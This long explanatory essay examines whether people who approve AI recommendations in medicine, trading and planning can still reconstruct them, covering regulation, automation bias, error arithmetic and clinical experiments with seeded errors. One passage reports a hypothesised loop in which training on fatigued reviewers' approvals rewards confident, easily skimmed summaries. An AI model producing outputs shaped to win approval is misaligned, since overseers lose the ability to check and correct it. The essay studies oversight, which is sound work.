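# Can human reviewers still reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI recommendations they approve?

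## What it means to reconstruct a recommendation

AI systems now propose diagnoses, trades, schedules and computer code, and in many workplaces a proposal takes effect only when a person, called the approver or reviewer, consents to it. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist opens a mammogram on which software has already marked an area and suggested a category from BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a scale for recording how suspicious a finding is. Category 2 means the finding is benign and the patient returns to routine screening. Category 4 means it is suspicious, and a biopsy usually follows. In this example, the software suggests category 4, and the radiologist looks at the image, agrees and signs.

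The signature looks the same whatever the radiologist did before signing, and it could rest on any of four quite different abilities.

### Four abilities behind one signature

In the least demanding sense, reconstructing a recommendation means following the explanation given for it. Suppose the software displays a coloured patch over a cluster of tiny calcium deposits, with a line of text attributing the score to the cluster's irregular shape. A radiologist who follows this understands what the cluster is and why irregularity would count towards suspicion. The explanation can still be wrong about the breast, if the deposits are smooth and round, or about the software, if the score came from something else in the image. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the output, and a reader cannot judge that from how sensible it sounds.

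Challenging a recommendation means noticing that it is wrong or unsupported and saying why. If the recommendation was category 4 but the right category was 2, the radiologist would point to the round, uniform deposits typical of benign change. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would stop every error but also lose every correct answer, so any test of this ability must measure both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects or makes wrong.

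Rederiving a recommendation means reaching the same conclusion, for the same main reasons, from the evidence of the case and without the machine's help. A radiologist given the images, the earlier films and the patient's history, but not the machine's suggestion, would need to arrive at category 4 because of the same cluster. The reasons matter because the scale has only a handful of categories, so a guess will sometimes match. A broader measure is unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task over many cases without seeing machine recommendations.

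People can often challenge a recommendation they could not have derived themselves. Someone with little training in mammography, for example, might notice that the software had compared the image with another patient's earlier film. Courts work in a similar way when they review the decisions of expert agencies. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), written records and stated reasons let generalist judges in the United States review an agency without replicating its expertise, and judges who do look at substance often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. But the paper also describes how procedural checks increasingly replaced substantive ones. A reviewer who can challenge a recommendation but not rederive it similarly risks checking only whether the paperwork is in order.

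Reviewers who are able to work out an answer themselves may not do so once an answer is already on the screen. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

The remaining ability is knowing how the machine computed its output. Anyone who has a modern neural network's model file can repeat the arithmetic, which multiplies and adds the pixel values through millions or billions of learned numbers. But usually nobody, often not even the developers, can translate that arithmetic into medical features and reasons. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of the difficulty, company secrecy and the opacity of the algorithm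 itself, which remains even when the model is open-source. The paper is about hiring software, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how well the makers of a mammogram tool understand how it computes its output. Older software is often much easier to trace. For example, a drug-interaction alert may come from one row in a table, which a pharmacist can look up.

Most oversight does not need that last kind of knowledge. A doctor, for example, can refuse a wrong dose without knowing how the system works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, which requires being able to do the task. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it, which is the same as challenging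 it. The most demanding is synergy, where people intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together outperform either alone. All three require challenging or rederiving. Gaube and colleagues allow that explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight, and an engineer who has to repair a system that keeps failing will want to know a good deal about its workings.

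### What the approver signs

Reviewers approve different things in different fields, so the work that reconstruction would involve also differs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors a system over many cases and retrains or redesigns it. Oversight is mostly real-time in clinical work and mostly systemic in trading.

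In clinical decision support, the approver signs a suggestion about one patient, such as a category, a likely diagnosis or a list of drugs. The evidence is usually at hand in the images, test results and history, and the approver belongs to a profession that did the same task before it had the software. Rederiving the recommendation means working the case again, which takes time, but the steps are clear.

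In algorithmic trading, a program sends and cancels orders within fractions of a second, so a person can seldom approve each one. The approver usually approves the model that generates the orders, along with its parameters, such as how fast it should sell, and its limits, such as the largest position it may hold or the loss at which it must stop. To rederive that decision, a reviewer would start from the data and assumptions and independently conclude that the model will behave acceptably within these limits. To challenge it, the reviewer might point out that the back-test, a trial run of the strategy on past prices, contains no day of market panic. An experienced trader who could judge any single order might still be unable to do either. Banking supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review of a model by informed, independent people who can bring about changes.

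In automated planning, the recommendation is a sequence of actions. The user describes the present state, the goal, the available actions and the constraints, and a search program called a solver returns a sequence that reaches the goal, often the cheapest or quickest it could find. Suppose a hospital uses a solver to order ten operations in one theatre. Within minutes, a reviewer can go through the list and check that each surgeon is on duty, that the instruments will be sterile in time and that a recovery bed will be free. This reveals any breach of a constraint the reviewer knows about. But no one will compare all 3,628,800 possible orders by hand to confirm that this one wastes the least time.

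Rederiving a plan, then, has to mean something more modest than repeating the solver's search. A competent reviewer could produce a workable schedule unaided and give the main reasons for its order, such as putting one operation first because its surgeon leaves at noon. The same knowledge helps the reviewer catch errors in the information given to the solver, which a step-by-step check against the written constraints will miss. If nobody entered the surgeon's noon departure, the schedule can satisfy every recorded constraint and still fail on the day.

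### Failing to find an error and failing to look for one

An investigator can learn very little about a reviewer from a wrong recommendation that the reviewer approved. The reviewer may have looked for faults but lacked the skill to see this one, or may have had the skill and never looked.

Failing to look is characteristic of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In guidance on clinical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Errors of commission come from following incorrect advice, as when the radiologist signs category 4 for a benign cluster. Errors of omission come from not acting because no prompt appeared, as when the software marks nothing and the radiologist misses a tumour. FDA adds that the bias grows when action is urgent, since the user has less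 time to consider other information.

A reviewer can fail to find the reasoning behind a recommendation because of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A trainee who has worked with the software since the first day is more likely never to have acquired the skill. Residual competence is what an approver can still rederive or challenge after some time working with the software.

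A fairly direct way to tell the two failures apart is to give the reviewer the same case, or a very similar one, without the machine's answer. A reviewer who merely was not looking should now get it right, while one who lacks the skill will fail again. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because more time, lighter workloads and a better screen layout may help a reviewer who does not look, but one who cannot find the error needs practice or teaching. The two failures may also reinforce each other, since a reviewer who stops looking for errors stops practising.

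Some reviewers notice an error but do not correct it. EDPS describes operators who hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, or because they feel insufficiently qualified to dispute it. It argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. This does not by itself prove bias, since officers could also have agreed with a good score after careful thought.

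### The American test for clinical software

Lawmakers have written rules that assume reviewers can do more than follow an explanation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The fourth condition is that its purpose must be to let that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Because the FDA does not review this software as a device, the clinician's own review becomes a large part of what protects the patient.

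FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January 2026. To satisfy the condition about independent review, FDA recommends that software makers name the intended user and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also show patient-specific information, including what is missing or unknown. Makers may use other approaches that achieve the same end. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

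The radiologist's mammogram software remains a device because it analyses an image, which rules out the exemption. A similar product in the guidance better shows how FDA applies the review condition. This software reads the patient's record, including the written mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the user is expected to have the necessary time and training. FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considers or which variables most influenced the list, and cannot judge whether the training and validation data resemble their own patients.

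By contrast, a product that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes. It identifies the practice guidelines it implements, shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and flags missing inputs. A kidney specialist with the guidelines open could work out the same list. The exemption is easiest to justify for software like this, where the professional has everything needed to rederive the answer.

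Having the materials to reconstruct a recommendation does not guarantee the ability to do it. The statute covers what the software is for, and FDA's recommendations cover what it displays. Neither requires a maker to show that clinicians who read the display catch wrong recommendations. FDA comes closest in its guidance, where it says developers may in some cases need usability testing, but it sets no passing score. Congress did not say how much reliance counts as primary reliance. FDA defines health care professionals broadly, including physicians, dentists, pharmacists and clinical social workers, and in its examples of qualifying software it assumes the user has enough time and training. Its recommendations include no later check on whether years of use have eroded that training.

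Rules specific to generative AI, which composes text or images, may follow. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, proposes no policy change. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that, as of October, the agency planned to draft guidance on the subject over the coming year.

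### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader, making human oversight a design requirement for every system it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Interpreting an output is close to following an explanation, and detecting anomalies and overriding an output amount to challenging it. The article does not require that an overseer be able to reach the answer unaided.

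Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed their start, which for many systems had been 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain systems in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. The reach of Article 14 may vary even after those dates. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit the Act's own requirements, including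 those on oversight.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list of things overseers must be able to do, and the article sets no catch rate, test or interval for retesting. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still show it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not say how to establish competence. The general duty to support staff's AI literacy, as the European Union rewrote it in 2026, expressly does not require a guarantee that any individual will reach a specific level.

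Article 14 comes closest to requiring an independent answer in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not specify whether the two people may see the machine's match, or each other's verdict, before they form their own.

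## Why approving and understanding can come apart

Both the American and the European rules assume that a reviewer who has the right information and the authority to say no will be able to use them. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself undermines this ability. The paper is about process plants and, in passing, aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with whatever went wrong.

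### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. These physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argues that working knowledge of a process develops only through using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge also notes that manual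 operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the plant's current state, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. A takeover also requires more skill than normal running, since it usually means that something is already wrong.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

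Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an attentive operator. If a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it may also be too poor to accept or reject them. She says the operator has "an impossible task". A computer could use methods and a speed that a person can follow, but it may then lose some of the performance that justified buying it.

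She also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and still had skills their successors would lack. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Not all of this applies to people who approve AI recommendations. A radiologist has a new case to answer every few minutes, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly, but the problem of rare errors does. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that if AI models seldom make mistakes, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed Bainbridge's paper three decades later and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.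 Studies of how reviewers perform without AI have begun to measure how much skill they lose.

### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. These are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files and running code, and occasionally stop to ask permission. The paper states the claim more strongly than Bainbridge did: "oversight degrades the overseer."

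Bainbridge's operator loses skill partly from having too little to do, whereas the user of an agent often has too much to review. Agents produce plans, tool calls and pages of reasoning text faster than anyone can read them, and they repeatedly request approval, so users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but skip the thinking that would have kept the programmers in practice.

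Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers more readily approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour such summaries. The next reviewer will then find it even easier to approve without thinking.

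The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show it happening. Their evidence that oversight wears people down is also indirect. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom, studies of overreliance, and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Much of this evidence concerns people using AI to do a task rather than approving what it has done. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt.

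### A minimum of understanding

If reviewers are likely to lose some understanding, the practical question is how much they need to keep. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, begin from what they call the Capability–Comprehension Gap, in which people perform better with AI while their own grasp of the task gets worse. Nobody notices the gap on an ordinary day, because the tests pass and the reports read well. It becomes visible when something abnormal happens and a person has to work out which assumption failed.

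They propose a lower limit, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role needs for oversight to mean anything. It has three parts:

- **Verification** is the ability to test an output for unsupported steps and contradictions, beyond whether it sounds plausible.
- **Reconstruction** is the ability to rebuild the main assumptions, dependencies and trade-offs under time pressure, without an automated summary.
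- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or escalate.

According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another.

They ask for a minimum and say outright that it does not require full reconstruction of the reasoning. A programmer need not remember syntax but must be able to reason about how the program can fail and which conditions must always hold. A doctor need not be able to diagnose without AI but must be able to build a differential (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), notice contradictions and know when to escalate. These requirements overlap with diagnosing more than they seem to, since building a differential is a large part of it. The most workable reading is that a reviewer must be able to work out the main grounds for a recommendation independently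 and can leave the rest to the machine, as with the operating-theatre schedule.

Lin and colleagues present no data and set no threshold for any profession, and their graph of understanding falling below the threshold is a sketch. They also do not test their claim that oversight collapses abruptly rather than declining gradually. If it does collapse abruptly, a hospital could try to find the threshold and keep its staff well above it, but if the decline is gradual, any minimum is a policy choice. They suggest unaided checks, such as reviewing patient charts that contain planted errors, which resemble the comprehension audits others have proposed. They leave it to future research to find out which abilities fade under which kinds of assistance.

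### When checking is easier than deriving

Reviewers sometimes don't need to be able to produce an answer, because checking one is easier. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without redoing the work, from unbounded ones.

Osano gives eigenvectors as one example of a bounded check. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a non-zero vector v that A multiplies by some number λ, so that Av = λv. Finding one takes some technique, but a person who doesn't know the technique can still check a proposed answer using only multiplication and addition. Suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a machine proposes v = (1, 1). Then Av = (3, 3), which is 3v, so v is an eigenvector.

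If the AI predicts that a population will grow exponentially, when it might instead level off along a logistic curve, the reviewer can't check the answer by substituting it into an equation. Deciding which model fits takes roughly the same knowledge as choosing one in the first place. Osano argues that it may take even more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

Most recommendations that people approve contain some parts that are easy to check and some that are hard. A trading reviewer can confirm in seconds that a program's largest position is within the firm's limit, but judging whether its assumptions would hold in a market panic takes expertise in markets and models. A pharmacist can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight far more easily than judge whether the drug is right. The danger is that a reviewer does the easy check, finds nothing wrong and approves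 the whole recommendation. Reviewers may not realise they have done this, since people judge their own comprehension poorly. Osano cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and how well they understood it.

Osano advises students to delegate only what they can verify independently. Applied to the workplace, this advice would make the safety of delegation depend on the particular task and reviewer, not just on the machine's average accuracy.

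### Certainty without reading every step

Osano counts judging a step in a proof as an unbounded check. But mathematicians can make it bounded by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A reader who trusts the checking program does not need to follow the argument.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and it was written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), before anyone could have read more than a small fraction of it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put its results on the Navier–Stokes problem,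 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fully into Lean.

People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the right claim. A flawless proof is of little use if the formal statement it proves differs slightly from the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes writing a formal statement of the hypothesis, along with much of the theory behind it, for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Checking a statement and its definitions is far less work than following the proof, but it still requires a specialist who knows the subject.

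Many mathematicians think understanding matters more than this kind of certainty. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise calls expanding human understanding the discipline's primary goal.

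Hospitals and banks, by contrast, mostly want the answer to be right. With a check as strong as Lean's, they could reasonably accept answers that nobody on their staff understood. Software and planning have some checks like this, for properties that someone has written down precisely. But no one can formally state "this is the best treatment for this patient" and have a computer prove it.

### The arithmetic of a weak reviewer

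Without a cheap and reliable check, a reviewer will miss some errors and will also turn some right answers into wrong ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and repairs, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The first term counts the machine's errors that remain after review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds. Here c is stricter than the catch rate because it excludes cases where the reviewer rejects a wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one. s excludes correct answers that the reviewer questions but eventually accepts, since these take time but don't reduce accuracy.

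The table compares a machine that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, over 1,000 hypothetical cases each. For both machines, the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and makes 5% of the correct answers wrong.

| | Machine wrong in 10% of cases | Machine wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors with no reviewer | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer repairs | 40 | 8 |
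| Machine errors that remain | 60 | 12 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 45 | 49 |
| **Errors after review** | **105** | **61** |

The reviewer slightly increases the number of errors when checking the weaker machine, but the same reviewer triples it when checking the better one, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to change wrongly.

Review breaks even when the reviewer repairs as many errors as they add, so that ec = (1 − e)s, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer repairs, and s is the share of its correct answers the reviewer spoils. Solving for s gives s = ec/(1 − e). If the reviewer repairs 40% of the errors, the break-even s is 0.04/0.90, or about 4.4%, at a 10% machine error rate, and 0.008/0.98, or about 0.8%, at a 2% rate. At the 2% rate, even a reviewer who repaired every error would add more errors than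 they repaired if they spoiled more than about 2% of the correct answers.

These figures count all errors equally, but errors are seldom equally harmful. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose the errors the reviewer fixes are, on average, k times as harmful as the ones the reviewer adds. With the weaker machine, review reduces total harm if 40k is greater than 45, so k must be above about 1.1. With the better machine, 8k must be greater than 49, so k must be above about 6. A reviewer who is good at catching the most harmful errors could therefore be worth having despite raising the total number of errors.

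The example also holds c and s fixed as the machine improves. If Bainbridge is right, c may fall, because the reviewer gets less practice and expects fewer faults. With c at 20% and the machine wrong 2% of the time, the break-even value of s is only about 0.4%.

### Should the doctor stay in the loop?

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla arguing that medicine is approaching this situation. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, adding a person to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

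Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. In one medical comparison, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. The essay offers two explanations, which correspond roughly to the two halves of the formula. Experts tend to distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, which raises s. They may also lose skill as they come to rely on AI, which lowers c.

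Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, where nobody has to get the facts from a frightened or forgetful patient. The authors make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Two of them also have a commercial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and other AI ventures.

Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way when the AI already has a well-chosen set of facts, but objects that the essay neglects much of what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. In a reply Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned the patients itself. Physicians made worse treatment recommendations than the AI even though they had access to its advice.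 This is better evidence than a written case, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because physicians with access to the advice may have decided without reading it.

The strongest argument for keeping a doctor is accountability. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing what to do next means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. That decision often has no single correct answer, so someone has to weigh the options with the patient and take responsibility for the result. The formula above can't settle such cases because it treats every answer as either right or wrong.

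Parsons and Rodman add that such ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". This requirement rules out a doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen, and it may be more than hospitals can expect of busy staff. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. Lin and colleagues conclude that where a job leaves people unable to verify what they approve, the blame for mistakes should shift to whoever designed the job.

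## Clinical experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Hospital records seldom show how many of an AI's errors reviewers correct, or how many of its correct answers they replace with wrong ones, because errors in approved recommendations can take months to discover and some are never found. Researchers therefore take cases with known answers and show clinicians a recommendation for each one, making some recommendations wrong on purpose without saying which. These deliberate mistakes are called seeded errors.

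### Why clinicians must also work without advice

An experiment that gives clinicians wrong advice also needs answers from the same clinicians, or similar ones, without the advice, because the case may simply be hard. Suppose 70 of 100 clinicians misjudge a scan when shown a wrong suggestion. If 60 of 100 get it wrong without the suggestion, the suggestion caused about 10 of the errors, and most of the errors come from lack of skill. If only 10 get it wrong without it, the suggestion caused about 60, and most of these clinicians could do the task but deferred to the machine.

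Correct advice helps some clinicians who would have failed alone, so comparing wrong advice with correct advice measures that benefit together with the harm from wrong advice, not the harm alone. The two sets of cases may also differ in difficulty.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

The mammogram experiment that EDPS summarised compared correct advice only with wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

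Inexperienced mammogram readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months and the most experienced for nearly eleven years. The groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told its novices from its experts.

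The inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to a needless biopsy in a clinic.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI, so there is no baseline for the inexperienced readers' 19.8% accuracy. The wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points if they would have got 30% of those mammograms right without AI, but by about 50 points if they would have got 70% right. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the very experienced readers' errors, but that group had only five members, and their accuracy without AI is also unknown.

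In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers used a commercial product and, instead of inventing errors, chose many cases it had actually got wrong. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. FDA calls such misses errors of omission. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also searched slightly less with AI, fixing on 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 without it.

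In the cases where the software had marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared only 21% unaided and 39% with the false marks on screen. The breasts looked suspicious to people too, and the false marks did not make the readers worse. Without the unaided round, the marks could easily have been blamed for the 61% of cases that readers got wrong while seeing them. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that readers are reasonably sceptical of false alarms. That seems generous, since they got most of these cases wrong in both rounds. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the same images a second time.

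AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test by a Milan team, led by Filippo Pesapane, of whether radiologists keep a correct answer after seeing wrong AI advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and an explanation. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When ordinary AI advice was shown first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 altered cases. When they recorded their own reading before seeing the advice, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180. They had just read those 61 cases correctly, so inability is a poor explanation for the errors, although a few of the first answers may have been lucky guesses.

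### An invented AI for ear infections

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. The participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that they believed came from an AI, so individual answers can be compared before and after the advice. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three.

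Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but accuracy on the three photographs with wrong scores fell from 41% to 25%. These three were harder to begin with, since participants working unaided had got 67% of the other photographs right.

Participants gave 777 answers to the three photographs in each round. In the first round 322 answers were right, and 174 of these, a little over half, became wrong once the participants saw the false scores. Another 411 answers were wrong in both rounds. These made up about 70% of the 585 wrong answers given with the advice on screen, so lack of skill accounted for more of the errors than the false scores did.

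Even the 174 may overstate the effect of the advice. People sometimes change their minds when they look again at a picture they are unsure of, and no group saw the photographs twice without scores.

The ear study also provides measured values for the formula in the previous section. The invented AI was wrong on 14% of the photographs. Participants answered correctly in 25% of those cases and incorrectly in 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Their combined error rate was 25%, which was lower than without the AI but higher than the 14% they would have had by copying every answer. A researcher chose the AI's error rate, so the study does not show how accurate a real ear-diagnosis tool would be.

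### When the advice is a full diagnosis

Doctors reading an image choose from a few categories, but in much of medicine they have to build a list of possible diagnoses from a patient's story, and the AI's advice may come as several paragraphs of fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this kind of advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

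Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT, running the now superseded GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the chatbot's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians did not have to use the chatbot, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

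Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the list of diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Reading a flawed recommendation may have hurt a physician's performance more than these averages suggest, because half the recommendations in that group were sound and some physicians did not consult any.

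Both groups worked on the same six cases, so case difficulty cannot explain the gap, though it might in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But no group worked without the chatbot, so the physicians who received flawed advice might have scored higher or lower than 73.3% alone. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but they could still have reduced it.

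Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a working tool that underlines relevant sentences in a child's medical record, matches them to the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each read four real records, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

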